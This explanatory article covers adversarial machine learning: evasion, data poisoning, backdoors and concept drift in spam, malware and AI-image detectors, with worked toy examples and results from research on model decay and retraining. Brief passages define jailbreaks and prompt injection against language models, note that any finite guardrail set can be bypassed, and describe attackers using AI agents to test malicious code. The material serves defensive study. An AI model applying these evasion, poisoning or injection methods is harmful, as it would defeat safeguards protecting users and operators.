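# Machine-learning models that are not updated against new attacks: how evasion and poisoning exploit them, and how defenders respond

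## How attackers exploit a model that stays fixed

Email providers use machine-learning models to filter spam. Antivirus companies use them to spot malicious programs, identity services to match a face to a document, and chatbot developers to refuse dangerous requests. In each case, the developer trains the model on a large set of past examples and then deploys it. Attackers can then try new methods every day against a model that stays the same until someone updates it.

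A deployed model is stale when attackers have begun using tactics absent from its training data and nobody has updated the model since. A spam filter can therefore become stale within a week of its release if spammers start using a new trick, or stay current for ten years if they don't.

The study of attacks on such systems is called adversarial machine learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a vocabulary for it, and the latest final edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor under the same title, SP 2400-102 E2026, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, and adds an index of those attacks. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft's terminology stays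 consistent with the existing literature, so the March 2025 definitions remain a sound starting point.

### What a finished model contains

Vassilev and colleagues divide machine learning into a training stage, in which an algorithm fits a model to data, and a deployment stage, in which the model makes predictions about new inputs. A security filter's training examples usually have labels such as "spam" or "genuine". Retraining repeats the training stage with newer examples and replaces the deployed model with the result.

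A toy spam filter illustrates the mechanics. It gives every word a weight and blocks any message whose weights add up to 2 or more. "Prize" has a weight of +3, "free" +2, "meeting" -2, "report" -1.5, and every other word 0. A message offering a "free prize" scores 5, so the filter blocks it.

Such weights can come from simple counting. One rule takes the share of spam that contains a word, divides it by the share of genuine mail that contains it, and uses the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

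weight = log₂ (share of spam with the word ÷ share of genuine mail with the word)

Suppose "meeting" appears in 5% of the spam in the training data and 20% of the genuine mail. The ratio is one quarter, so the word's weight is -2. "Prize" has a weight of +3 because it is eight times as common in spam as in genuine mail. The filter stores only these weights. It contains no general representation of fraud or advertising that would help it detect a trick nobody had tried when the developer collected the data.

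Larger models pick up much subtler patterns, but they share the limitation to a considerable degree. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues observe in *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2023) that classifiers trained on malicious and harmless examples often do reasonably well on known attacks and their close variants but hardly ever detect new ones. A developer can instead train a model on normal behaviour alone and have it flag whatever deviates. This tends to catch more new threats, but the alarms are hard to explain because the model contains no description of any attack.

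Ceschin and colleagues cite two 2019 findings on how often new attacks appear: 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, and 30% of the Windows malware released daily may belong to unknown families. The Gmail figure counts only emails that Google's defences stopped, so it measures how fast attackers vary their material but not how much of the variation gets through.

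### Evasion

The spammer in the toy example now adds the words "meeting" and "report" to the "free prize" message. The score falls to 5 - 2 - 1.5 = 1.5, so the filter delivers it. This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input at the time of use so that a finished model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues call the altered input an adversarial example. Much of the research concerns changes to images that are too slight for a person to notice. The practical limits are different for spam and malware. The reader may well notice the extra words, but the message must still sell the prize, and a disguised malicious program must still run.

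The knowledge a spammer needs depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, so the spammer could read the list of weights and pick the words with the most negative weights. A neural network has no such readable list, but the attacker can calculate its gradient, which gives the change in the output for a tiny change in each part of the input. In the toy filter, the gradient is the list of weights. In 2013, two research groups independently used gradients to fool neural networks. Dalvi and colleagues, who treated the contest between attacker and filter as a formal game, had shown in 2004 that linear spam filters were open to the same kind of manipulation.

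Most spammers cannot see inside the filter, but they can open an account with the email provider and send themselves messages. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes this kind of black-box attack as exploration followed by exploitation. During exploration, the attacker submits probes and notes only whether the system accepts or rejects each one. The toy filter rejects "free prize". It also rejects the message with only "meeting" added, which brings the score to 3, or only "report", which brings it to 3.5. It accepts the message with both words added. During exploitation, the attacker uses the successful probe as a pattern for many more messages.

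Four probes are enough here because the filter has four words. A real model has far more inputs to search through, yet Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. To send even fewer, an attacker can train a substitute model, work out an attack on it, and then use that attack against the real model. This is called a transfer attack. Researchers used a substitute model to get past the security company Proofpoint's email protection, though the demonstration did not lead to attacks by criminals.

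This searching is more useful to an attacker when the model stays the same. If the weights are unchanged next month, what the spammer learned from probing still holds, and the same search helps with every message sent in the meantime. The search is also becoming easier. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes and technology for Congress, describes a June 2026 case in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026). An attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. The agents looked for new techniques in published security research, tried them in test environments and reported the results.

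Attackers can evade a model without doing any calculation. One of the real cases Vassilev and colleagues describe is ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check claims for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else. That figure includes only the attempts the company noticed, and it doesn't show what share succeeded. According to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey did succeed in getting fake driving licences verified by wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

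Language models face two further forms of attack when in use. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give answers its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user. The same request can be phrased in an enormous number of ways, which makes a fixed set of safeguards hard to complete. Vassilev has proved that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will get around them, as NIST explained in June 2026. The proof does not show attackers how to find that prompt, and defenders can still make the search harder.

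### Poisoning and backdoors

The developer of the toy filter can respond by retraining. Users report the spam that reached them, the developer adds those messages to the training data, and the share of spam containing "meeting" rises from 5% to 14%. The word is now only slightly more typical of genuine mail than of spam, so its weight shrinks to about -0.5. The same happens to "report". The spammer's message now scores 5 - 0.5 - 0.5 = 4, and the filter blocks it again.

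A small drawback is that a colleague's message asking "Are you free for the meeting?" now scores 1.5 instead of 0, because "meeting" offsets less of the score added by "free". The message still arrives, but it is only half a point below the cutoff.

The spammer has learned that the filter adapts to the spam it receives. He floods the provider with spam containing "meeting" until 40% of the spam in the next training set includes the word, twice the share in genuine mail. After retraining, the word's weight is +1, so the colleague's question scores 3 and the filter blocks it.

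| | Original filter | After retraining | After the flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of "meeting" | -2 | -0.5 | +1 |
| Weight of "report" | -1.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| "Free prize" | 5, blocked | 5, blocked | 5, blocked |
| "Free prize" with "meeting" and "report" | 1.5, delivered | 4, blocked | 5.5, blocked |
| "Are you free for the meeting?" | 0, delivered | 1.5, delivered | 3, blocked |

This is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack raises the filter's false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flags, without getting any of the spammer's own messages through. An office that keeps losing genuine mail may well switch the filter off. Vassilev and colleagues class this as an availability attack, and researchers demonstrated an attack of this type against a real spam filter design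 in 2008.

Every message in the flood was spam and was correctly labelled as such, so careful labelling would not have helped. Vassilev and colleagues use the term clean-label poisoning for attacks in which the attacker supplies examples but does not control their labels. They consider it a realistic threat for malware detectors in particular, because anyone can submit files to the shared platforms where security companies get their training data.

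If the developer had left the original filter alone, the flood would have had no effect and the colleague's question would still score 0. But every spammer who knew the two extra words would still get through, and the false negative rate, the share of malicious inputs that a detector lets pass, would have climbed as more spammers learned the trick. Both retraining the filter and leaving it fixed carry risks, and which is larger depends on how many spammers learn the trick and how much of the training data one of them can supply.

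Poisoning can also be much harder to notice. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, usually planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the spammer spends a few months sending harmless newsletters that all contain the odd string "zx41". Nobody reports them, so they enter the training data as genuine mail. The string ends up 64 times as common there as in spam, which gives it a weight of -6. A "free prize" message containing "zx41" then scores -1 and is delivered. The developer won't find the backdoor by testing on ordinary mail, because ordinary mail does not contain the string.

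Vassilev and colleagues trace backdoor attacks to work on image classifiers in 2017. Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choosing. The trained classifier then put any picture with the patch into that class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A backdoor requires the attacker to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use. Freezing a model does not protect it against poisoning that has already happened, because the backdoor stays in the frozen model.

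### Drift, with and without an attacker

Models lose accuracy without any attacker as well, because the world they were trained on moves. Researchers call this concept drift. Write x for an input, here the words of an email, and y for the correct answer, spam or genuine. As *Learn to Adapt* (2022), a work on detecting drift in security data, sets out, the joint probability of inputs and answers splits into two factors:

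p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y|x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each kind of email arrives, and p(y|x) describes how likely an email with given words is to be spam. Concept drift is a change in p(x), p(y|x) or both. *DenDrift* (2021), a method for profiling computers on a network, calls drift virtual if only p(x) changes and real if p(y|x) changes, whether or not p(x) also changes.

Both kinds of drift can occur without an attacker. In the week before a conference, mail about meetings becomes more common but its meaning stays the same, which is virtual drift. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of virtual drift. Inputs may concentrate in one part of the range the model already covers, as with the conference mail, or they may extend beyond it, as when people begin to write "webinar" and the filter has no weight for the word. Real drift would occur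 if the company started a prize draw for its staff. Messages about a "free prize" would then often be genuine, but the filter would still block them at a score of 5.

For a fixed model f, which always gives the answer f(x) to the input x, the effect on accuracy is a sum over all inputs:

error rate = Σ p(x) × p(y ≠ f(x) | x)

Real drift changes the second factor, the chance that the model's fixed answer is wrong. Virtual drift does not change that chance, but it can still raise the total by making the model's existing mistakes more frequent. For example, the toy filter wrongly blocks "Are you free at noon?", which scores exactly 2. If people send more such messages, the filter will make more errors even though no message's meaning has changed. This is one reason to accept the position of *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) that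 real drift is the more urgent problem but virtual drift should not be ignored.

An evasion attack usually changes both factors at once. Suppose the provider handles 100,000 emails a week, and ten of them, all genuine, contain all four of the filter's words. The spammer then sends 990 spam emails that also contain all four. The frequency of such messages rises from 0.01% to about 1%, and the probability that one of them is spam rises from 0 to 99%. The filter still delivers them all, so roughly 1% of all mail is now delivered spam.

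The attack looks like any other sudden drift in these numbers, but its cause is different. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) gives three features of adversarial drift, which attackers cause by changing their behaviour to get past the model. Only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed model because the attacker studies it first, and the attacker intends the change to make the model fail. Conference mail meets none of these conditions, and it would have arrived whatever weights the filter had. The spammer chose "meeting" and "report" because this filter gave them negative weights, and would have chosen other words against another filter. The attacker therefore looks for places where p(y ≠ f(x) | x) can be made large, which ordinary drift reaches only by accident.

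The difference matters for drift detectors, which defenders use to flag inputs unlike the training data for human review or retraining. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most detectors treat drift as independent of the deployed model, and that an attacker can manipulate the detector too. Missing labels also limit detection. *DenDrift* looks only for virtual drift because its data, from the security company F-Secure, came without labels, and an operator waiting for analysts to label new inputs has much the same problem. Ceschin and colleagues found that drift detectors did not work as intended in realistic security experiments.

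Defenders also cannot safely respond to every alarm by retraining on the latest data. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that guard industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal behaviour shifts over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later attack.

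### Four views of what to do

Sethi and colleagues divide defences into proactive ones, which increase the time and effort an attacker needs to degrade a model, and reactive ones, which shorten the delay between an attack and the repair. Much of the disagreement about stale models is about how far a defender can rely on either kind, and there are four views.

- Defenders should update their models as fast as attacks change, because attackers will sooner or later find a way past anything that stays fixed.
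- Developers should build protection that keeps working without updates, so that safety does not depend on noticing each new attack in time.
- Updating is itself a risk that defenders must control, because anyone who can influence the new training data can influence the next model.
- Defenders should worry less about carefully crafted attacks, because most real attackers get what they want by simpler means.

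## How quickly models lose accuracy and resistance when they are not updated

The choice between these views depends partly on how fast a model gets worse when it isn't updated. It can get worse in two ways. Suppose spammers replace "prize" with "gift", a word for which the toy filter has no weight. A "free gift" message scores 2, so the filter still blocks it, but only just. A spammer had to add both "meeting" and "report" to get a "free prize" message delivered, but either word alone is enough for a "free gift" message. The filter has become easier to fool on purpose, although it still blocks the undisguised message. If spammers then switch to "complimentary gift", the message scores 0 and gets through without any disguise.

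Researchers have measured many times how much accuracy outdated models lose on new attacks, and the loss is often large. They have tested much less often whether these models also become easier to fool on purpose, and the evidence for that is weaker.

### Testing a model on later data

Researchers often test a classifier by shuffling their examples and holding some back. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the shuffled data into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. This works well if future inputs will resemble past ones. But malware comes in families of closely related programs, and shuffling puts members of nearly every family into the training data. The model then does well on their relatives in the test. Once deployed, it also has to classify new families that have no members in its training data.

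Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for a more realistic test of Android malware detectors:

- Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
- The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must come from the same dates. Otherwise the model may simply learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by spotting functions that Android added later.
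- The share of malware in the test data must match the share in real use, which they put at about 10% for Android.

The last rule matters because of how researchers usually score detectors. Precision is the share of flagged apps that really are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious apps that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

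A malware detector's F1 score can change with the share of apps that are malicious, even if the detector stays the same. For example, a detector might catch 80% of malware and wrongly flag 2% of harmless apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 80 and raises 18 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.81. If 900 are malicious, it catches 720 and raises 2 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89.

Pendlebury and colleagues applied the rules to 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. Drebin, a linear model that weights features such as the permissions an app requests, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 under the rules. MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by how their functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. When the researchers kept the dates in order but used 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.96. A published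 F1 is therefore a poor guide to a detector's future accuracy unless the test keeps the dates in order and uses a realistic share of malware.

A single F1 for the whole test period also hides when the losses occur. The researchers therefore calculate F1 for each month and summarise the results as the area under time, or AUT. For N months, it is the average of the means of successive monthly scores:

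AUT = 1 ÷ (N − 1) × Σ (F1 in month k + F1 in month k + 1) ÷ 2

The sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive months. The means of neighbouring months are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.45. Their sum, 1.85, divided by 3 gives an AUT of 0.62. A detector that never made a mistake would score 1. AUT does not show whether performance rose or fell, since the same scores in reverse order would also give 0.62. It is therefore best read alongside the monthly results.

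In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed models trained on 2014 apps over the next four years, using 259,230 apps in all. Drebin scored 0.85 in cross-validation, but its AUT over the 48 months was 0.50, falling from 0.72 in the first year to 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two. The decline was uneven, as Drebin recovered to 0.55 in months 43 to 45 and then dropped to 0.14 in the final three.

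A more complex model did not solve the problem. DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features as Drebin, did better than Drebin in the second year but ended with a four-year AUT of 0.49. Training Drebin on a higher share of malware did not help much either. When Kan and colleagues raised that share from about 10% to 95%, the number of malicious apps Drebin missed over four years fell from 13,251 to 5,878, but its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 48,891.

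### Newer results on malware

Those models and apps are now old, but detectors tested on newer data also decay. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, assembled just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015 for lack of data. They trained four common types of model on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, gave these results:

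| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 0.59 | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 0.47 | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The other three models missed between 64% and 70% of the malware in the last period. The share of malware missed is a more reliable sign of decay than the F1 score because it does not depend on the mix of malicious and harmless apps. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of each but could not find enough malware for several years, including 2023 to 2025, so the mix changes between years and differs from real use. The share missed still varied widely between years within each period.

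How quickly a model loses accuracy also depends on the collection of apps. Haque and colleagues repeated the test on an older collection, API Graph, training on apps from 2012. LightGBM missed 22% of the malware from 2013, 48% from 2014 and 45% from 2015 to 2018. It missed much more at the start than it had on the newer collection, but its miss rate changed little after 2014.

Windows detectors can stay accurate for longer. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-tree model on Windows programs that had appeared by September 2019 and tested it on programs from the following twelve months. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91, with most of the drop in the last few months.

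The results also separate known malware families, which were in the training data, from new ones, which were not. In October 2019, the model missed 3.6% of the malware from known families and 50.3% from new ones. By September 2020, it missed 15.3% from known families and 27.0% from new ones, while new families' share of all malware had grown from 3.4% to 15.1%. Weighted by those shares, the overall miss rate rose from about 5% to 17%. Roughly four fifths of that increase came from changes within known families, although new families were still harder to detect.

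Detectors can also lose accuracy because harmless inputs change. Some malware generates new domain names by algorithm so that its operators can still reach infected computers after defenders block the old addresses. *DRIFT* (2026) trains detectors of such names on data from 2017 to 2019 and tests them on data from 2020 to 2025. Most of the existing detectors got worse over time, partly because legitimate businesses adopted new styles of domain name, which the detectors increasingly mistook for malicious ones.

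### Detectors of AI-made images

Detectors of AI-made images face a similar problem whenever a new image generator comes out. Researchers usually test them on generators absent from their training data, but often ignore the order in which the generators were released. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes AI-GenBench, a benchmark that trains detectors on images from older generators and tests them on images from newer ones. It covers 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024.

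The best recent evidence on images that people actually share comes from the social network X, where users can attach explanatory notes to misleading posts. For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected 10,866 AI-made images from posts with such notes, dated 2023 to 2025, and matched them by year with the same number of real photographs that had misleading captions. They ran six systems on the images without further training.

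RINE, a specialised detector, flagged 74.7% of the AI-made images from early 2023 but only 39.3% of those from late 2025. BFree, another specialised detector, fell from 70.7% to 41.7%, and Gemma 3, a general model that handles text and images, fell from 82.2% to 62.2%. The share of real photographs that the systems wrongly flagged stayed fairly stable. RINE's accuracy of 54% in late 2025 implies that it wrongly flagged about 31% of real photographs, so it was flagging AI-made images only slightly more often than real ones.

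These figures compare older images with newer ones and do not track a detector from its release. RINE dates from 2024 and BFree from 2025, so the images from early 2023 are older than both. Gemma 3's results may also be inflated, because Chrysidis and colleagues used the same model to help label the images. A manual check confirmed 91% of a sample of the AI-made labels.

Other recent results show a smaller decline. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) compares five detectors trained on the same data. It scores them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI-made image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. One detector, RINE, had an average AUC of 85.6% across all 33 generators in the test and 83.7% on the 14 released after December 2024. DINO-MAC had the largest drop, from 91.5% to 85.6%.

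However, the 33 generators include the 14 new ones, which makes the drop look smaller than it is. Without them, RINE averages about 87% on the older 19, a gap of 3 points. The gap is about 10 points for DINO-MAC, while the detector SPAI shows no decline.

The two sets of results are compatible, because AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images. If newer AI-made images all score a little lower than older ones but still higher than most real photographs, the AUC barely changes. But a detector in use needs a cutoff, and many of the newer images may fall below it. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) assumes a fixed cutoff and no labelled images from future generators, and compares this situation to a malware detector applied to new malware families. The test on X is closer to that situation. The detectors in the two comparisons were also trained on different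 data, so the choice of measure may not explain the whole difference.

### Whether old models are easier to fool on purpose

All of these results come from inputs that researchers collected and did not alter. To learn whether age also weakens a model against deliberate evasion, researchers have to attack models of different ages and compare the results. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift*, a May 2026 study from Birzeit University and the University of Central Florida, does this for Android malware detection.

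*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) uses KronoDroid, a collection of apps dated from 2008 to 2020. One part contains 78,137 apps that ran on real phones, and the other contains 63,991 that ran on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. The data describe each app by 166 static features, such as the permissions it requests, and 288 dynamic features, which count the requests it makes to the operating system while running. The researchers trained and tested models in three ways:

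- In the same-year test, the training and test apps came from the same year. This gave the baseline.
- In the cross-year test, a model trained on one year faced apps from other years without any update.
- In the expanding-window test, the researchers trained on all the data up to a given year and tested on later apps, as if the operator had kept retraining.

They tested seven classifiers: two tree-based models, a nearest-neighbour model and four neural networks. For each set of training data, they used a logistic regression as the substitute model for transfer attacks. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, much as the toy filter does.

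One method, FGSM, calculates the substitute model's gradient and takes a single step in the direction that increases its error, changing only the most influential features. The other, SPSA, estimates such a direction from random trial changes. After either attack, the researchers rounded the results to valid values, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't.

Adversarial accuracy is the share of altered apps that a classifier still gets right. The researchers measured how far it fell below the same-year baseline:

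loss = adversarial accuracy in the same year − adversarial accuracy in the later year

Under FGSM, the loss grew with the number of years between training and testing. This tendency was measured with a rank correlation, which equals 1 if every longer gap brings a larger loss and 0 if there is no tendency. For static features, the correlation was 0.76 on the emulator data and 0.69 on the phone data. For dynamic features, it was 0.68 and 0.56. All four correlations were statistically significant, though the one for dynamic features on phones only narrowly (p = 0.046). The results for the longest gaps come from the fewest models, since only a model trained on apps from 2008 can be tested on apps twelve years newer.

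The correlations do not by themselves show that old models are easier to fool. A classifier that has become worse at judging ordinary apps will also get more altered apps wrong, even if the alterations have no effect. The attack success rate, here the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones, helps to separate the two. The study's summary figures for FGSM are as follows:

| Features and data | Training data | Accuracy on unaltered apps | Accuracy on altered apps | Attack success rate | Loss from baseline |
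|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, emulator | One year | 80.7% | 49.8% | 22.2% | 10.5 points |
| Static, emulator | All years so far | 82.7% | 56.3% | 25.6% | 3.6 points |
| Static, phones | One year | 86.1% | 59.6% | 18.2% | 9.6 points |
| Static, phones | All years so far | 87.4% | 61.5% | 23.6% | 1.4 points |
| Dynamic, emulator | One year | 74.3% | 72.8% | 0.3% | 18.0 points |
| Dynamic, emulator | All years so far | 60.5% | 57.2% | 3.1% | 22.7 points |
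| Dynamic, phones | One year | 78.2% | 77.3% | 0.2% | 16.9 points |
| Dynamic, phones | All years so far | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.6% | 18.7 points |

With dynamic features, the models trained on one year of data lost 17 or 18 points. Nearly all of that was an ordinary decline in accuracy, since the attack changed almost none of their predictions.

Static features give a better test because the attack worked on them. For each un-updated model, the researchers divided the attack success rate in later years by the rate in the same-year test. The median ratio was 1.02 on the emulator data and 1.00 on the phone data, so a typical old model was no easier to fool than a new one, among the apps it still judged correctly. But attacks on models trained on the earliest years succeeded more often as the gap between training and testing widened. In several settings, accuracy also fell faster on altered apps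 than on unaltered ones. The study describes the effect as dependent on the configuration and does not claim that drift causes it.

The table shows the direction of change more reliably than its size. If a single classifier labelled 80.7% of apps correctly and then lost 22.2% of those correct answers, it would still label 62.8% correctly, well above the 49.8% in the first row. Such mismatches can arise when researchers summarise each measure separately across many models and years.

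For static features, retraining on all the earlier years reduced the loss from 10.5 to 3.6 points on the emulator data and from 9.6 to 1.4 points on the phone data. Having more data was only part of the reason, because the loss was still only 3.6 points when the researchers limited the phone training data to 3,747 apps, the same number as for a single year, but drew them from all the years so far. Training on just the latest three years helped less, with a loss of 6.8 points.

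For dynamic features, retraining made the loss larger and also reduced accuracy on unaltered apps. The researchers suggest that old examples can dilute what a model learns from recent ones. For static features, retraining led to more correct answers on altered apps relative to the baseline, but even then the attack success rate was slightly higher than before.

The attacks were also fairly weak. Rounding to valid values removed every change that SPSA made to static features and most of its changes to dynamic features on the emulator data, so its success rate of zero throughout doesn't measure the classifiers' strength. FGSM's changes survived the rounding but, as the table shows, had almost no success on dynamic features. A logistic regression is also a crude substitute for a neural network, and an adaptive attacker who probed the real classifier might have done much better against both old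 and new models.

More importantly, the researchers changed the lists of numbers that describe apps and never built the altered apps. Some of the changes might stop an app from installing or working. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) show how much this can matter in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, where they attacked a Windows detector that its operator adapts to new malware every month. Altering the numbers with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, while rewriting working programs without that knowledge succeeded 13% of the time. Because the attackers' knowledge also differed, the need to keep the programs working does not explain the whole gap.

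The same experiment shows that an up-to-date model can still be easy to fool. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, found the same with seven Android detectors over three years. Monthly updates with newly labelled apps nearly doubled the detectors' F1 averaged over time, but a fixed attack prepared in advance still succeeded almost every time. Adversarial training, which trains the model on examples altered by an attack, stopped nearly all of these attacks but did little to slow the detectors' ordinary loss of accuracy over time. An attack that already works almost every time against a current model can hardly become more effective as the model ages.

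### How much of the decay attackers caused

Two of Sethi and Kantardzic's conditions for adversarial drift can help in looking for the attackers' part in a model's decline: only the malicious inputs change, and they change in response to the deployed model.

The results from Haque and colleagues seem to fit the first condition, since missed malware rose to 64% while false alarms did not rise. But stable false alarms don't prove that harmless apps stayed the same, because a model that looks for signs of old malware will tend to pass anything unfamiliar, including a new kind of harmless app. Malware also changes for reasons unrelated to detection, such as changes to Android or new ways for criminals to make money. The decline on AI-made images has an ordinary explanation too, since companies want their generators to make more realistic pictures whether or not anyone is running a detector.

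None of the archived collections can meet the second condition, because researchers trained these models later on old data. No malware author in 2016 was trying to evade a model that Haque and colleagues built years afterward. Malware authors did respond to the antivirus products of their own time. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that they often submit early versions to public scanning services such as VirusTotal and revise them until no product flags them. Some of these changes would presumably also help evade a research model that relies on similar features, but the collections do not record which ones.

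The labels can also hide successful evasion. Kan et al. and Haque et al. both label an app harmless if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flags it, and malicious if at least four do. Malware that evades every product is therefore labeled harmless, and a detector that misses it is scored as correct.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that the date when a malware sample was created is not generally available. Researchers instead use dates such as when an app was last updated or when a program first appeared in a collection. An old program that enters a collection late makes the later test easier than it should be, which hides some of the model's loss of accuracy.

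A deployed detector may therefore perform worse than these tests suggest if attackers can probe it directly, or better if the attackers it faces are trying to evade a different product.

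## The case for updating models as fast as attacks change

The detectors in these tests lost accuracy because nobody updated them, so the most direct remedy is to update them quickly. The argument for speed starts from the attacker's costs. A spammer recovers the cost of probing the filter by reusing the disguise that works. The number of messages that get through depends on how long the disguise keeps working:

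messages delivered = messages sent per day × share delivered × days until the update

If a spammer sends 10,000 disguised messages a day and the filter lets 80% of them through, a provider that takes 30 days to update the filter will deliver 240,000 of them, while one that takes a day will deliver 8,000. The spammer puts the same work into the disguise in both cases, so quick updates can make an attack unprofitable even if defenders never stop one in advance.

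Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues made an early version of this case for malware detection in *Approaches to adversarial drift* (2013). Their proposal, summarised in Baqazi's course slides of the same title, treated a detector as a series of models, each retrained on what had arrived since the last, because training a model once and then testing it does not suit data that attackers keep changing. They also wanted detectors to be responsive, meaning that once the defender knows the right answer for an important input, the next model should get it right.

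Ordinary retraining doesn't guarantee this. Learning algorithms allow some mistakes on the training data to do better on new data. If users report only three copies of the toy spammer's disguised message, and the training set contains many thousands of emails, the weights will barely change and the next filter will deliver the message again. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore combined the model with lists of known malicious and known harmless items. The lists classify exact copies immediately, and the model handles variants.

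### The update cycle and the delay in labels

To update a model, the defender has to notice that inputs have changed, choose which new examples to examine, obtain correct labels for them, and then retrain, check and deploy the model. The attack keeps working until the updated model is deployed. For malware, the slowest step is often labelling, because malicious programs are built to look harmless and it may take an expert to recognise them. In 2015, the security company Damballa reported that antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month.

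Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, built and tested a complete cycle. They used 1.1 million programs that people had submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. After training a first model on the 2012 programs, they produced a new one every week. The training labels came from several places:

- If antivirus products agreed that a program was malicious, it got that label.
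- If they had missed it but the current model was very confident that it was malicious, it also got that label.
- Of the programs still undecided, those with the highest scores went to a human reviewer.
- All the others counted as harmless.

Without the reviewer, the system caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, about as good as the best antivirus products on VirusTotal. With 10 reviews a day it caught 77%, and with 80 it caught 89%. The sample contained roughly 1,200 programs a day, so 80 reviews covered about one in fifteen. A large antivirus company then received more than 300,000 programs a day, too many to review one in fifteen, but it could have trained on a sample as Miller and colleagues did.

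Miller and colleagues simulated the reviewers. They gave the system labels based on antivirus scans made at least eight months after a program first appeared, which amounts to a reviewer who never makes a mistake. When they instead simulated a reviewer who recognises 90% of malware and mislabels 5% of harmless programs as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%, still well above the result with no reviewer.

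The same study shows how much late labels cost. The figures below are for the system without reviewers, at a false positive rate of 1%:

| When correct labels reach the training data | Malware caught |
|---|---|
| Only if someone happens to submit the program for another scan | 76% |
| Four weeks after the program first appears | 80% |
| One week after it first appears | 84% |
| Immediately | 92% |

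No defender can have perfect labels immediately, and even the figures for one and four weeks are optimistic, since some malware goes undetected for longer. But the table gives direct evidence that getting accurate labels sooner produces a better detector. Researchers who train on labels that only became available later, as many do, will therefore overestimate how well updating works in practice.

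Retraining more often also helped, but Miller and colleagues found that the benefit began to level off at intervals of about two weeks. An operator who already retrains every two weeks may therefore gain more from getting labels sooner than from retraining every day.

### Choosing which examples to label

Experts can label only a small share of new inputs, so the defender needs a way to choose which ones. In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues look for inputs far from anything in the training data. They train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from that list. The numbers serve as the input's coordinates.

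*Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) describes two penalties used in training. The reconstruction loss is high if the compressed version of an example leaves out too much information. The contrastive loss is high if examples of the same class lie far apart, or if examples of different classes lie closer together than a set margin. After training, each known class, such as a malware family, should form its own cluster.

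The detector then compares the new input's distance from the centre of a class with the distance that is typical for that class. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) gives the score as:

drift score = |d − m| ÷ (b × m)

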